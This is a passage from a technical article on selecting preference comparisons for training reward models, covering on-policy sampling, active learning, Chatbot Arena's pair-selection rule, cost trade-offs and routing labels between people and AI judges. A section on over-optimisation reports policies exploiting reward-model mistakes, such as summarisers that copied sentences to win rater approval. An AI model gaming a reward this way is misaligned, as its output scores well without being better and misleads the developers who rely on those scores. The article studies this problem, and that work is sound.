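A prompt can also be too easy for the model to learn from. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the developers had the model answer each reinforcement learning prompt eight times and removed the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. The model learns from each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of all responses to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

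During training, the system discards such prompts and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful ones. The developers call this "active sampling", although it doesn't choose questions for raters. It also avoids the main weakness of uncertainty sampling, which is that an even split in people's comparisons may be pure noise. When a program checks answers to a maths problem, a mixture of right and wrong means that the model can solve the problem, but not reliably.

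Developers also use rules to choose the responses. Anthropic used rejection sampling to show workers the responses that its reward model scored highest, which moved the comparisons towards better text. Unlike disagreement within a committee, a high score from a single reward model doesn't indicate whether the model already predicts people's judgement of the response well or has badly overrated it.

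By contrast, Olmo 3's rule of always rejecting the worst response makes the difference within each pair as large as possible. The rule requires judging every response before forming a pair. This is practical with an AI judge, but having people do it would use up the labels that active selection is supposed to save. Delta learning needs no judgements because it assumes that the larger model is better.

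Developers also filter comparisons after people have answered. Anthropic left out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, as Meta did for Llama 3. This can improve the training data, but the developer has already paid for the discarded labels. The number of discarded near-ties gives a rough idea of how much a developer could save by predicting them in advance.

### What the published accounts leave open

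A developer may have used active selection even if its description of data collection doesn't mention it. A company could rank prompts or pairs by uncertainty before sending them to raters and still call the result preference data. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic also date from 2022, so they don't show how the two companies choose comparisons for the models they train now. Even Meta's long account of Llama 3 omits the number of human comparisons.

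The procedures that developers have described in detail use recent models and simple rules, and one well-documented open model was trained without new human comparisons. It is not known how often companies use uncertainty estimates without reporting it.

### Chatbot Arena chooses which models to compare

Chatbot Arena, a large public website, ranks models and doesn't train them, but its operators have described a rule that does use uncertainty to choose comparisons. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators use the votes to calculate Bradley–Terry scores. They can choose only which two models answer the prompt.

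The rule they published in 2024 favours the pair of models for which one more vote would reduce the margin of error most. In simplified form, if n is the number of votes so far for a pair of models and v is the variance of those votes,

weight = √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

The first term is the current margin of error and the second is the margin after one more vote. For two evenly matched models, v is 0.25, and the weight is about 0.00025 after 100 votes and 0.0000079 after 1,000. The site would therefore show a pair with 100 votes about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. If one model wins 90% of the time, v is 0.09 and the weight is 40% lower than for an evenly matched pair with the same number of votes.

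Chatbot Arena therefore collects more votes on closely matched models, while Meta discarded near-tied pairs of responses when it trained Llama 3. Chatbot Arena estimates how often one model beats another, and averaging many noisy votes makes that estimate more precise. A reward model is usually trained on only one vote per pair of responses, so the noise in that vote doesn't average out in the same way.

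Chatbot Arena's uncertainty is also much easier to calculate. A hundred models make only 4,950 possible pairs, and the operators know how many votes each pair has received. People who collect comparisons for training work with new prompts and responses every time. They have no earlier votes to count, so they have to estimate the uncertainty from the reward model.

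## Why does sampling from the current model work so well?

On-policy sampling corrects many of the reward model's most harmful mistakes, even though the collector never estimates where that model is uncertain. It works because training pushes the policy toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly, so those responses appear in the samples people compare.

### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

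A reward model first learns from responses that the starting model wrote. The policy update then makes high-scoring responses more common, so the policy begins to write text unlike most of those responses. The reward model scores such text less accurately, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors don't cancel out, because training favours high scores. Suppose that the policy's usual responses deserve a score of 5 and get 5, while an unfamiliar kind deserves 3 and gets 7. The policy will switch to the unfamiliar kind, so its scores will rise as its responses get worse. Researchers call this reward-model exploitation, or over-optimisation. The Pong agent that learned to play endless rallies is an example.

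During training, the policy also generates far more responses than raters judge, so it can easily produce an overrated one that no rater has seen.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, reproduced the problem in a simulation. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained a smaller one, with 770 million, on its choices. They then trained policies against the smaller model and evaluated them with the larger one. As the policies moved away from the starting model, they first improved and then got worse. The two preference models also agreed less and less about the policies' responses, which were becoming less like the ones the smaller model was trained on.

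Fresh comparisons interrupt this process. Once the policy has switched to an overrated kind of response, the new comparisons contain mostly responses of that kind. Raters reject them when they see something better, the reward model lowers their scores, and the next policy update makes them rarer.

### How often raters see a rare kind of response

Suppose every response is either type A or type B. If the model gives type B with probability q, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2q(1 − q).

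| Share of type B responses | Chance that a pair compares A with B | Expected comparisons of A with B in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| **1%** | 1.98% | 20 |
| **60%** | 48% | 480 |

Suppose the starting model gives type B responses 1% of the time, and raters prefer type A in 60% of comparisons between the two. With only 20 such comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that B wins most of them, and the reward model may then score B above A. If the policy update raises B's share to 60%, the mistake affects 60% of responses instead of 1%.

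But the next 1,000 pairs contain about 480 comparisons of A with B. The chance that B still wins most of them is less than 1 in 100,000. The collector would have needed about 24,000 pairs from the starting model to get 480 such comparisons.

On-policy sampling corrects overrated responses much better than underrated ones, because the policy tends to produce underrated responses too rarely for raters to compare them often. Suppose that raters prefer B to A 60% of the time, but the first 20 labels happen to favour A. The policy then produces B less often. If B's share falls to 0.1%, the next 1,000 pairs contain only about two comparisons of A with B, so the mistake can last a long time.

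If B starts at 0.01%, the first 1,000 pairs have a more than 80% chance of containing no comparison of A with B. The policy may still move towards B if the reward model has learned from other responses to score B's qualities highly. Otherwise, on-policy sampling may never find B, however good it is.

### Early tests with fresh labels

The best-known experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write summaries, training two models with 60,000 labels each. They collected one model's labels throughout training and the other's entirely on the starting model's responses. Three raters then compared the two models' summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority's choice counted.

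In the introduction to their paper, they report that raters preferred the online model 71% of the time on Reddit posts, but their results table gives 64% for those posts and 65% for news articles. All three figures favour online collection, though differences between training runs could account for much of its advantage. In the same table, an online model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 by 60% to 40% on the Reddit posts, even though extra labels shouldn't make a model worse.

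Offline data did about as well when the task was to continue a story in a particular style. With 5,000 labels for each method, raters split 50–50 between the offline and online models on positive writing and preferred the online model 52–48 on vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need very little data. A reward model that can already recognise cheerful writing probably stays accurate as the policy's writing becomes more cheerful.

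Fresh labels only train the reward model to predict what raters choose, which isn't always what the developers want. The online summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, and they liked summaries made by copying the first three sentences even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. More comparisons from the same raters would have reinforced the copying.

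By 2024, AI judges had made it practical to label every pair during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the current policy write two responses at a time, asked an AI judge to choose between them, and applied a DPO update. Their offline version used DPO on an existing set of human comparisons. Human raters then compared the best online model with the best offline one.

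| Task | Online model won | Tie | Offline model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summarising Reddit posts** | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| **Helpful conversation** | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| **Harmless conversation** | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

This is a much bigger advantage than Ziegler and colleagues found, but the two methods differed in more than the source of the responses. The AI judge was a much larger model than the policy. When Guo and colleagues used a judge the same size as the policy, the online model won only 35.8% of automated comparisons with the offline one on summaries, compared with 82.1% when they used the largest judge. The online method also used far more labels. It overtook the offline method after about 4,000 training steps, by which point the judge had labelled about 512,000 pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that plentiful fresh labels from a strong judge work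 well, but it can't show whether fresh responses reduce the number of labels needed.

Guo and colleagues also tested the danger of an outdated reward model more directly, by repeating the online training with the judge replaced by a reward model that was trained in advance and then left unchanged. The resulting policy won less than 30% of the time against the policy trained on the judge's fresh choices. They argue that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change, although theirs may also have been less accurate than the judge from the start.

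### Fresh responses without fresh labels

Tang and colleagues showed that on-policy sampling can help even when the simulated rater, a larger model, provides no new labels. Their offline policy learned directly from the rater's labels. Their online policy learned from pairs of its own current responses, with a fixed, smaller preference model choosing the better response in each pair. Although these choices only approximated the rater's, the online policy generally did better at the same distance from the starting model and reached a higher peak on all four datasets.

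The online policy received no extra information about the simulated rater's preferences, so part of the advantage must come from the responses the policy trains on. Tang and colleagues tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Online data covers a wider range of responses** | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on the result | Little improvement, except on data from Chatbot Arena |
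| **The offline responses are too poor** | Train offline on pairs written by finished online policies | The policy's win rate stayed low |
| **Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad** | Compare each policy's accuracy at picking winners with the quality of its own writing | Accuracy hardly predicted quality |
| **The training formula works badly offline because it contrasts two responses** | Train the policy only to imitate the winning response | The gap remained on two of three tasks, but shuffled online data now did about as well as online training |
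| **The policies are too small** | Increase the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling the pairs removed most of the online run's advantage, even though the policy saw the same responses and labels. The policy seems to learn most from a pair when it is currently likely to write those responses. Light shuffling did no harm, which supports the common practice of collecting comparisons from a few recent models. Offline training also worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

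A developer can get this part of the benefit by using an existing reward model to score new responses, without paying for any human labels. This doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model, though, and the online policies in this experiment eventually got worse too.

### The coverage condition

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, offer a mathematical explanation for the advantage of fresh responses. It uses the idea of coverage, which measures how well one model's responses represent what another model might write. Let π(y | x) be the probability that a policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the starting model. Global coverage means that some number C satisfies

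π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy. In the earlier example, one possible policy always gives type B. C must therefore be at least 100 if the starting model gives B 1% of the time, and at least 10,000 if it does so 0.01% of the time. If the starting model never gives B, no value of C is large enough.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail badly without global coverage, even if it fits the available comparisons well. In their counterexample, there are three possible responses, but the starting model gives only the first two, so the comparisons contain no information about the third. A policy can match the preferences between the first two almost perfectly while moving some of its probability to the third, which may be terrible.

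Methods that sample from the current policy need only local coverage. The same inequality has to hold, but only for policies within a certain distance of the starting model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average over the policy's own responses of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Training has to sample from the policy to estimate this average. If the policy starts to give the third response, that response appears in the samples, the ratio is very large, and the penalty makes the policy less likely to give it again. DPO takes no such samples, so nothing in its training discourages the third response.

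Song and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the starting model's responses, the shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε. C is never larger for local coverage than for global coverage and may be much smaller, so the guarantee for online methods is at least as strong.

The theory compares methods that start from the same fixed comparisons, so "online" again means fresh responses, not fresh labels. Song and colleagues used the theory to design a hybrid that applies DPO to existing comparisons and estimates the KL penalty from new, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with the hybrid and 44.4% with plain DPO. The hybrid also had a lower KL divergence from the starting model, at 49 compared with 69 for plain DPO.

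The proof covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that DPO usually fails on other models' responses. The Olmo 3 developers used DPO successfully on pairs of responses written by Qwen models.

### When other models' responses work better

More recent results show that the best source of responses depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, using either the model's own responses or existing ones from the UltraFeedback dataset. The same AI judge labelled both sets. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, corrected for length.

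| Model | Before training | After training on existing responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3, 8 billion parameters** | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| **Zephyr, 7 billion parameters** | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| **Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters** | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 improved three times as much when trained on its own responses as on existing ones, while Zephyr improved more than twice as much on existing ones. But after Zephyr had done one round on existing responses, a second round on its own raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on existing ones. Llama 3 did best with two rounds on its own responses, reaching 44.5%.

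Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses and later benefits more from high-quality ones. The example with types A and B suggests why. A weak starting model may rarely write a good response, so it can't learn what one looks like from its own pairs, but it can learn this from another model's responses. Once it sometimes writes good responses itself, comparing its own attempts becomes useful.

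The benefit may also depend on the task. According to *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. Llama 3's large gain in the previous experiment doesn't fit this pattern well, because many AlpacaEval prompts are open-ended. *SIMPLEMIX* treats on-policy and off-policy data as complementary and combines them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. The developer generates one batch of responses from the current model before DPO starts or resumes and adds it to an existing dataset, and so doesn't need a rater on hand throughout training.

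Asghari and colleagues' offline and periodic methods provide a good recent comparison for judging the effect of fresh labels. The two train their models in much the same way, but only the periodic method switches to newer policies' responses during collection. It achieved much higher win rates than the offline method with the same number of labels. Their continuous online method did too, but that result is harder to attribute to fresh labels because the researchers also changed the policy update by adding a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to the training signal. Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, even though it was still receiving fresh labels.

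### How on-policy sampling selects comparisons

Drawing pairs at random from the current model already favours some comparisons over others. The chance of drawing two responses together is proportional to the product of their probabilities under the current model. Labels therefore concentrate on responses that the current model gives often, where a mistake in the reward model affects the most output. Training has also made responses with high reward-model scores more common, so raters see many that the reward model is likely to have overrated. A formula based on the value of information would favour some of the same comparisons, but sampling from the current model finds them without an uncertainty estimate.

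In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, an uncertainty-based rule barely improved on random choice. Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the current policy's own responses already make informative pairs, which leaves a selection rule little to add. The explanation is plausible, but they drew the candidates for both methods from the current policy, and testing it would require a comparison with candidates from other sources.

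The policy's probabilities also don't show which preferences the reward model has already learned. After 480 comparisons have settled whether raters prefer A to B, the collector will keep paying for more as long as the policy produces both types. Many other pairs don't compare A with B because both responses are the same type. These make up about 520 of every 1,000 pairs when B's share is 60%, and about 980 when it reaches 99%.

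Two responses of the same type can be almost identical, like the earlier pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Asghari and colleagues picked that pair because the reward estimates differed least on it, so a typical random pair would be less alike. They had tried to increase variety by sampling each token from the five most likely tokens. If the model always chose the most likely token, both responses in every pair would be identical.

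Fresh responses don't protect against a flawed judge either. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, it preferred some policies in more than 90% of comparisons, even though their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Every new label came from the same judge, so sampling from the current policy gave training more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes.

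Active selection among the policy's own responses can only choose from what the policy writes, so it doesn't help when good responses are too rare. If type B has a probability of 0.01%, sixteen responses to each of 1,000 prompts will include about 1.6 of type B on average, so even a perfect selection rule could usually show raters only one or two. To find more, a developer has to bring in responses from other models, as in Zephyr's training, or change how the policy generates candidates, for example by adding a bonus for rare responses.

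## Why is explicit query selection rare, and when does it pay?

Sampling from the current model finds many useful comparisons on its own, so active selection has less to add. Developers may also have practical reasons for avoiding it, but they have published few of them. The closest evidence is *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of researchers who work on language processing. It found the same three obstacles to active learning as a survey more than 15 years earlier: setup is complicated, the savings are uncertain, and the software tools are inadequate. These answers concern active learning in general, so we can't infer from them why OpenAI or Meta chose simpler methods. The explanations below are hypotheses, some much better supported than others.

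### Raters waiting for the model

Scheduling may be one reason active selection is rare. A company has to keep its hired raters supplied with work, but if a program uses the latest labels to choose the next questions, raters may sit idle while the reward model retrains. Shin and colleagues had this problem with only six participants, and gave them random queries instead. No large developer has said it avoided active selection for this reason, so this explanation is conjecture.

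Collectors can avoid most of the waiting by selecting in batches. They score a large pool of candidates, send raters the few thousand highest-scoring pairs, and retrain the model while people work through them. The risk is that many pairs in a batch test the same preference. In the earlier example with four reward models, the most informative pair contrasted a short response with a detailed one, and its first label provided 0.53 bits. A thousand similar pairs would all score just as highly before anyone labeled them, but together they could never provide more than 1 bit, because they only show whether raters prefer brevity or detail. A batch rule therefore has to limit the number of similar pairs, for example by keeping the prompts varied, as BAL-PM does.

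Query selection may need only a few batches of labelling. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a method that divides labelling between people and an AI judge. Labelling in several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over labelling everything at once. But rounds that each covered 4% of the data worked about as well as rounds that covered 8%, and the paper recommends about two batches. Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 would have left time to score candidates in between, so scheduling alone is a weak explanation for why explicit query selection is rare.

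### Pairs on which people disagree

A better-supported explanation is that the pairs that look most informative may be near-ties, so the collector pays for answers that are mostly noise. Near-ties became common as Llama 2 improved, and uncertainty sampling favours them by design. Rules based on disagreement should avoid them, but they didn't always in Hejna and Sadigh's robot experiments. The evidence is weaker for text, because Gleave and Irving's disagreement rule failed along with uncertainty sampling.

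One remedy is to choose questions that people can answer. Information gain did this well in the driving and robot experiments of Bıyık and colleagues. Another remedy is to help raters answer the questions they get. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building training data for a family of reward models. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions. The researchers then added each set to the same starting data and trained a reward model on the result.

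| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing added (starting data only)** | 71.0 | |
| **The conversation and the two responses** | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| **Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair** | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| **Also search engines, AI assistants and a full checking procedure** | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Some apparent noise evidently comes from raters who lack information they need, such as whether a piece of code runs. Tools can't settle differences in taste, though, and several of the benchmarks have correct answers, which favours fact-checking. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

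Careful checking makes each label more expensive, which in turn strengthens the case for choosing pairs well.

### Examples that the model cannot learn

An active learner can also waste labels on examples that people answer easily but the model can't learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The paper tested eight selection methods, including uncertainty sampling and information gain, with five models on four datasets. At each step, the program revealed the existing labels for another 10% of the pool and retrained the model.

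None of the methods consistently beat random choice, and some did worse. The researchers varied the amount of starting data from 5% to 50% of the pool, in case the models had started with too little data to judge their own uncertainty. They also built two small datasets, about sports and food, with only 20 possible answers each. Neither change made active selection reliably better than random choice.

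To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and recorded how much probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, the probability stayed low throughout. They inspected 100 of these examples from each of the two large datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some questions required reading text in the picture or using outside knowledge. Others needed several steps of reasoning, or had more than one correct answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

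The selection methods picked many of these examples early. Their uncertainty formulas measured only how unsure the model was or how much its predictions varied, not whether more labels would help. A model that can't read will be unsure about every sign, and a few thousand more labels won't teach it to read.

Removing half of the pool, mostly unlearnable examples, made active selection two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter gave a smaller advantage, and removing a tenth gave a smaller one still. This is good evidence that unlearnable examples caused active selection to fail in these experiments.

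It is less clear how much the result applies to preferences between texts. Today's language models are far more capable than those models were, but a small reward model may still be unable to tell which of two mathematical proofs is correct. If so, its uncertainty about proofs will remain high no matter how many comparisons people make.

One remedy is to remove unlearnable examples before selecting, but Karamcheti and colleagues needed the labels for the whole pool to find them. They present the removal as a diagnosis and suggest that future systems could learn to predict which examples are learnable. Settles and Craven's older method, which favours candidates that resemble the rest of the pool, would probably help little here, because it guards against isolated outliers and these examples form large groups that resemble one another. A simpler precaution is to track whether labels of a certain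 kind improve the model's predictions on similar examples, and to stop buying them if they don't.

### Labels that outlive the model

Labelled data often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced. Settles warned in 2009 that such data might be less useful to a different kind of model, a concern that *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) calls the "test of time".

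Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested active learning on sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and on marking the names of people, places and organisations. In each experiment, one model chose the examples, and either the same model or a different one learned from them. The table gives some of their results for uncertainty sampling with a fifth of the pool labelled. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and higher is better.

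| Task and model trained | Random examples | Examples it chose itself | Examples another model chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Movie reviews, recurrent network** | 67.2 | 67.0 | 65.1 or 65.8 |
| **Customer reviews, convolutional network** | 74.1 | 74.8 | 74.5 or 71.5 |
| **Names (OntoNotes), linear model** | 77.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| **Names (OntoNotes), neural network** | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

Across the text-sorting results, selection beat random choice in 60.9% of cases when the same model chose the examples and learned from them, but in only 37.5% when the models differed. On the naming task, selection helped consistently in both situations, so the problem depends on the task. It also occurs with newer models than those Lowell and colleagues used. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports that BERT and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models of similar size and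 ability, could not replace each other as selectors on a naming task.

Nobody has shown that this concern influenced preference collection, but developers do reuse comparisons. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the comparisons it had collected so far. Suppose a developer buys 25,000 selected comparisons instead of 50,000 random ones, and the current reward model learns equally well from either set. If the selected comparisons are no more useful than random ones to next year's reward model, that model starts with half as much useful data, and the developer may have to spend the money it saved on more comparisons.

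Random comparisons of a model's own responses also go out of date, which is why Meta mainly used the latest batches for DPO. The objection is therefore strongest when a developer plans to keep the labels for years, and weak when the developer would replace most of them within months anyway. Developers can also hedge by choosing some comparisons at random.

### Measuring progress with selected data

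Selected comparisons are deliberately unrepresentative, so testing a reward model on them gives a misleading estimate of its accuracy in ordinary use. Suppose a reward model predicts raters' choices 80% of the time on easy pairs and 55% of the time on hard ones, and that 10% of ordinary pairs are hard. Its accuracy in ordinary use is 77.5%. If a selection rule raises the share of hard pairs in the dataset to 80%, the same reward model's measured accuracy falls to 60%.

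This matters to developers who, like Anthropic, also use fresh comparisons to measure progress between versions of a model. The statistical problem is certain to arise, but a collector can easily solve it by setting aside a random share of the comparisons for evaluation and selecting the rest. With 2,000 random labels, the estimate of 77.5% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points.

Checking whether the selection rule itself works is harder. Lowell and colleagues point out that this requires training on a fairly large random sample for comparison, which active learning is meant to avoid paying for. A small early trial may mislead, since early advantages often didn't last. At least one selection rule beat random choice in three-quarters of their text-classification experiments, but the best rule varied, and a collector has to commit to one in advance. Even the seemingly minor choice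 of word representations changed the results noticeably.

This uncertainty probably explains the rarity of explicit query selection better than any single objection to selected data does. It matches what the surveyed researchers reported, and a careful developer would get the same impression from the mixed results on robots, summaries and pictures. The developer would have to pay for the engineering before finding out whether it saved anything.

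### A break-even rule

Whether that gamble is worthwhile depends on what a label costs. Let N be the number of labels needed under random choice and c the cost of each. Let g be the label saving, so that g = 2 means selection needs half as many labels. Write s for the computing cost of selection per label bought, including all the candidates scored and rejected, and F for the fixed cost of building and testing the system. Selection pays when

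N × c > (N/g) × (c + s) + F

The left side is the cost of random collection and the right side is the cost of active selection.

The table uses invented figures for a project with N = 50,000, c = $2, s = $0.10 and F = $20,000. It varies the label saving and the price of a label. In the last row, experts provide 5,000 labels at $50 each.

| Labels | Label saving (g) | Cost of random choice | Cost of selection |
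|---|---|---|---|
| **50,000 from raters at $2** | 2 | $100,000 | $72,500 |
| **50,000 from raters at $2** | 1.1 | $100,000 | about $115,500 |
| **50,000 from an AI judge at $0.002** | 2 | $100 | $22,550 |
| **5,000 from experts at $50** | 1.1 | $250,000 | about $247,700 |

Solving the inequality for g gives the smallest saving that pays:

g > N × (c + s) / (N × c − F)

With raters at $2, this comes to about 1.31, so selection has to eliminate roughly a quarter of the labels before it saves any money. With experts at $50, it comes to about 1.09. If F is greater than the total cost of random collection, selection can't save money no matter how many labels it eliminates.

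A developer who collects comparisons repeatedly can reuse the same system, so the fixed cost matters less. If F were zero, raters at $2 would require a g of only 1.05. The AI judge would still require a g of 51, because scoring the candidates costs 50 times as much as labelling one of them.

The rule omits some costs. Selected pairs are often harder, so people may take longer to judge them. In the first row of the table, selection saves money until a selected label costs $3.10, 55% more than a random one. Setting aside 2,000 random labels for evaluation would add $4,000 but leave most of the saving. Selection can also slow training. Oh and colleagues measured a 20-fold increase in the time per round with their selection method. A developer that rents thousands of processors might lose more money from waiting than it saves on raters.

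The value of g is also the hardest number to predict. In the hypothetical project, a developer who expects it to be 2 gains $27,500 if the forecast is right but loses $15,500 if g turns out to be 1.1. The bet breaks even on average if the better outcome has a probability of about 36%. Given the results of the earlier experiments, a developer could reasonably decline that bet for ordinary comparisons and accept it for expensive ones.

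### Which comparisons deserve a person?

When an AI judge can label all 50,000 pairs for $100, there is no reason to ration its labels. People's time is still expensive, so the useful decision, called routing, is which pairs to send to them.

Routing, or choosing which pairs to send to a person instead of relying on an AI judge, requires a different score from ordinary active selection. A pair is worth sending if the judge is likely to be wrong about it and the person is likely to be right. Suppose the judge is wrong about 25% of pairs. If people check pairs at random for $2 each and always answer correctly, each corrected mistake costs $8 on average. If a routing rule can find a group in which the judge is wrong half the time, the average cost per corrected mistake in that group is $4.

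One way to build such a rule is hybrid preference routing, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2025 and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes. For different ways of dividing a dataset between people and an AI judge, the method predicts how good a reward model trained on the resulting mixture would be, then uses the predictions to choose the division. Estimating the value of a whole mixture is closer to estimating value of information than to measuring uncertainty. The experiments on hybrid routing covered reward models and picking the best of several responses, and left open whether the benefit carries over to training a policy. *Who Should We Listen to More?* itself selects comparisons for people to label within a limited budget and uses AI labels for the rest, aiming to represent groups whose preferences differ.

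*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) applies the idea without people. A reward model that takes little compute scores most responses, and a strong AI judge handles the cases where the reward model is uncertain. This worked better than sending the judge random cases. The paper proposes sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators as future work.

### Finding the AI judge's mistakes

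*RLTHF* does direct its doubtful cases to people, at least in simulation. It looks for mistakes as follows:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, guided by a short description of the task.
2. The program trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair, it then subtracts the score of the response that the judge rejected from the score of the one that the judge preferred, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
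3. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the reward model learned from the other pairs, so the program trusts it. A strongly negative gap means that the label contradicts the general pattern, and the program reverses it without asking anyone. People label pairs next to this group, where the gap is low but the right answer is less obvious.
4. The program trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels it trusts most, then repeats the process. It usually includes each human label four times so that the much more numerous AI labels don't drown it out.

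Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. They ran it on a random quarter of each dataset and used the resulting reward model to label the rest. With human labels for 6% of the Anthropic data, the reward model's accuracy rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o as the judge. With human labels for 7% of the Reddit data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

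They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. The table shows how often another AI judge preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the policy before DPO.

| Source of the labels | Anthropic comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o only** | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| **GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people** | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| **RLTHF, with the same number of human labels** | 58.1% | 62.3% |
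| **People only** | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results look excellent, but nobody labelled anything new for them. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original human choices in the two existing datasets. They then reversed the choices that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the Reddit labels. The program revealed labels from these altered datasets, and they were treated as the truth throughout.

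Xu and colleagues altered the labels because the originals contain many errors, and policies trained on the altered labels did better. But the change removes much of the disagreement that makes real near-ties hard to use. It also makes the labels that stand in for human answers depend partly on one reward model, while the method uses another to find mistakes. The 89.6% accuracy therefore doesn't measure agreement with the original raters, and real raters would probably give the method less reliable answers.

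The comparison with random choice has another weakness. The random baseline, as Xu and colleagues describe it, simply mixes human labels with the AI judge's, while RLTHF also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels when it trains the reward model. In a separate test with a weaker AI judge, targeting human labels without these two steps barely helped. Accuracy on the Anthropic data rose from 75.0% to 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 75.7% with no human labels and 87.7% with the full method. A fair test of the routing rule would apply the same repetition and filtering to randomly chosen human labels.

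### New human work in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues took their 40 million preference pairs from existing public datasets. Human annotators made new judgements about some of them under the checking procedure described earlier, and AI judges labelled many more.

The work began with eight rounds of people and AI judges labelling side by side. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. The program then searched the public data for pairs similar to those it had found difficult. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct answer, the number of similar pairs it retrieved was

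k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

Each wrong prediction added eight new pairs, each correct prediction made with 60% confidence added four, and each correct prediction made with 95% confidence added one. The AI judges labelled these new pairs after being shown similar human-labelled examples.

This reverses the usual routing. People's answers show where the reward model fails, and AI judges supply most of the extra labels there. The rule also relies on the model's actual mistakes rather than its estimated uncertainty, so it can detect an error the model makes with complete confidence, if people have checked a similar pair.

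Liu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part in a smaller experiment covering one round. Having AI judges alone filter the public pairs improved the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Having people filter them improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the score from using AI judges alone. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million pairs that nobody had checked didn't improve the reward model.

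Human judgement was therefore still worth paying for in 2025, even when cheap labels were almost unlimited. The advantage may shrink, because Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models as judges on this scale, and AI judges have improved since. The experiment also doesn't show how much careful routing saves, because they did not compare the chosen pairs with the same number of random ones.

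### Mistakes that look certain

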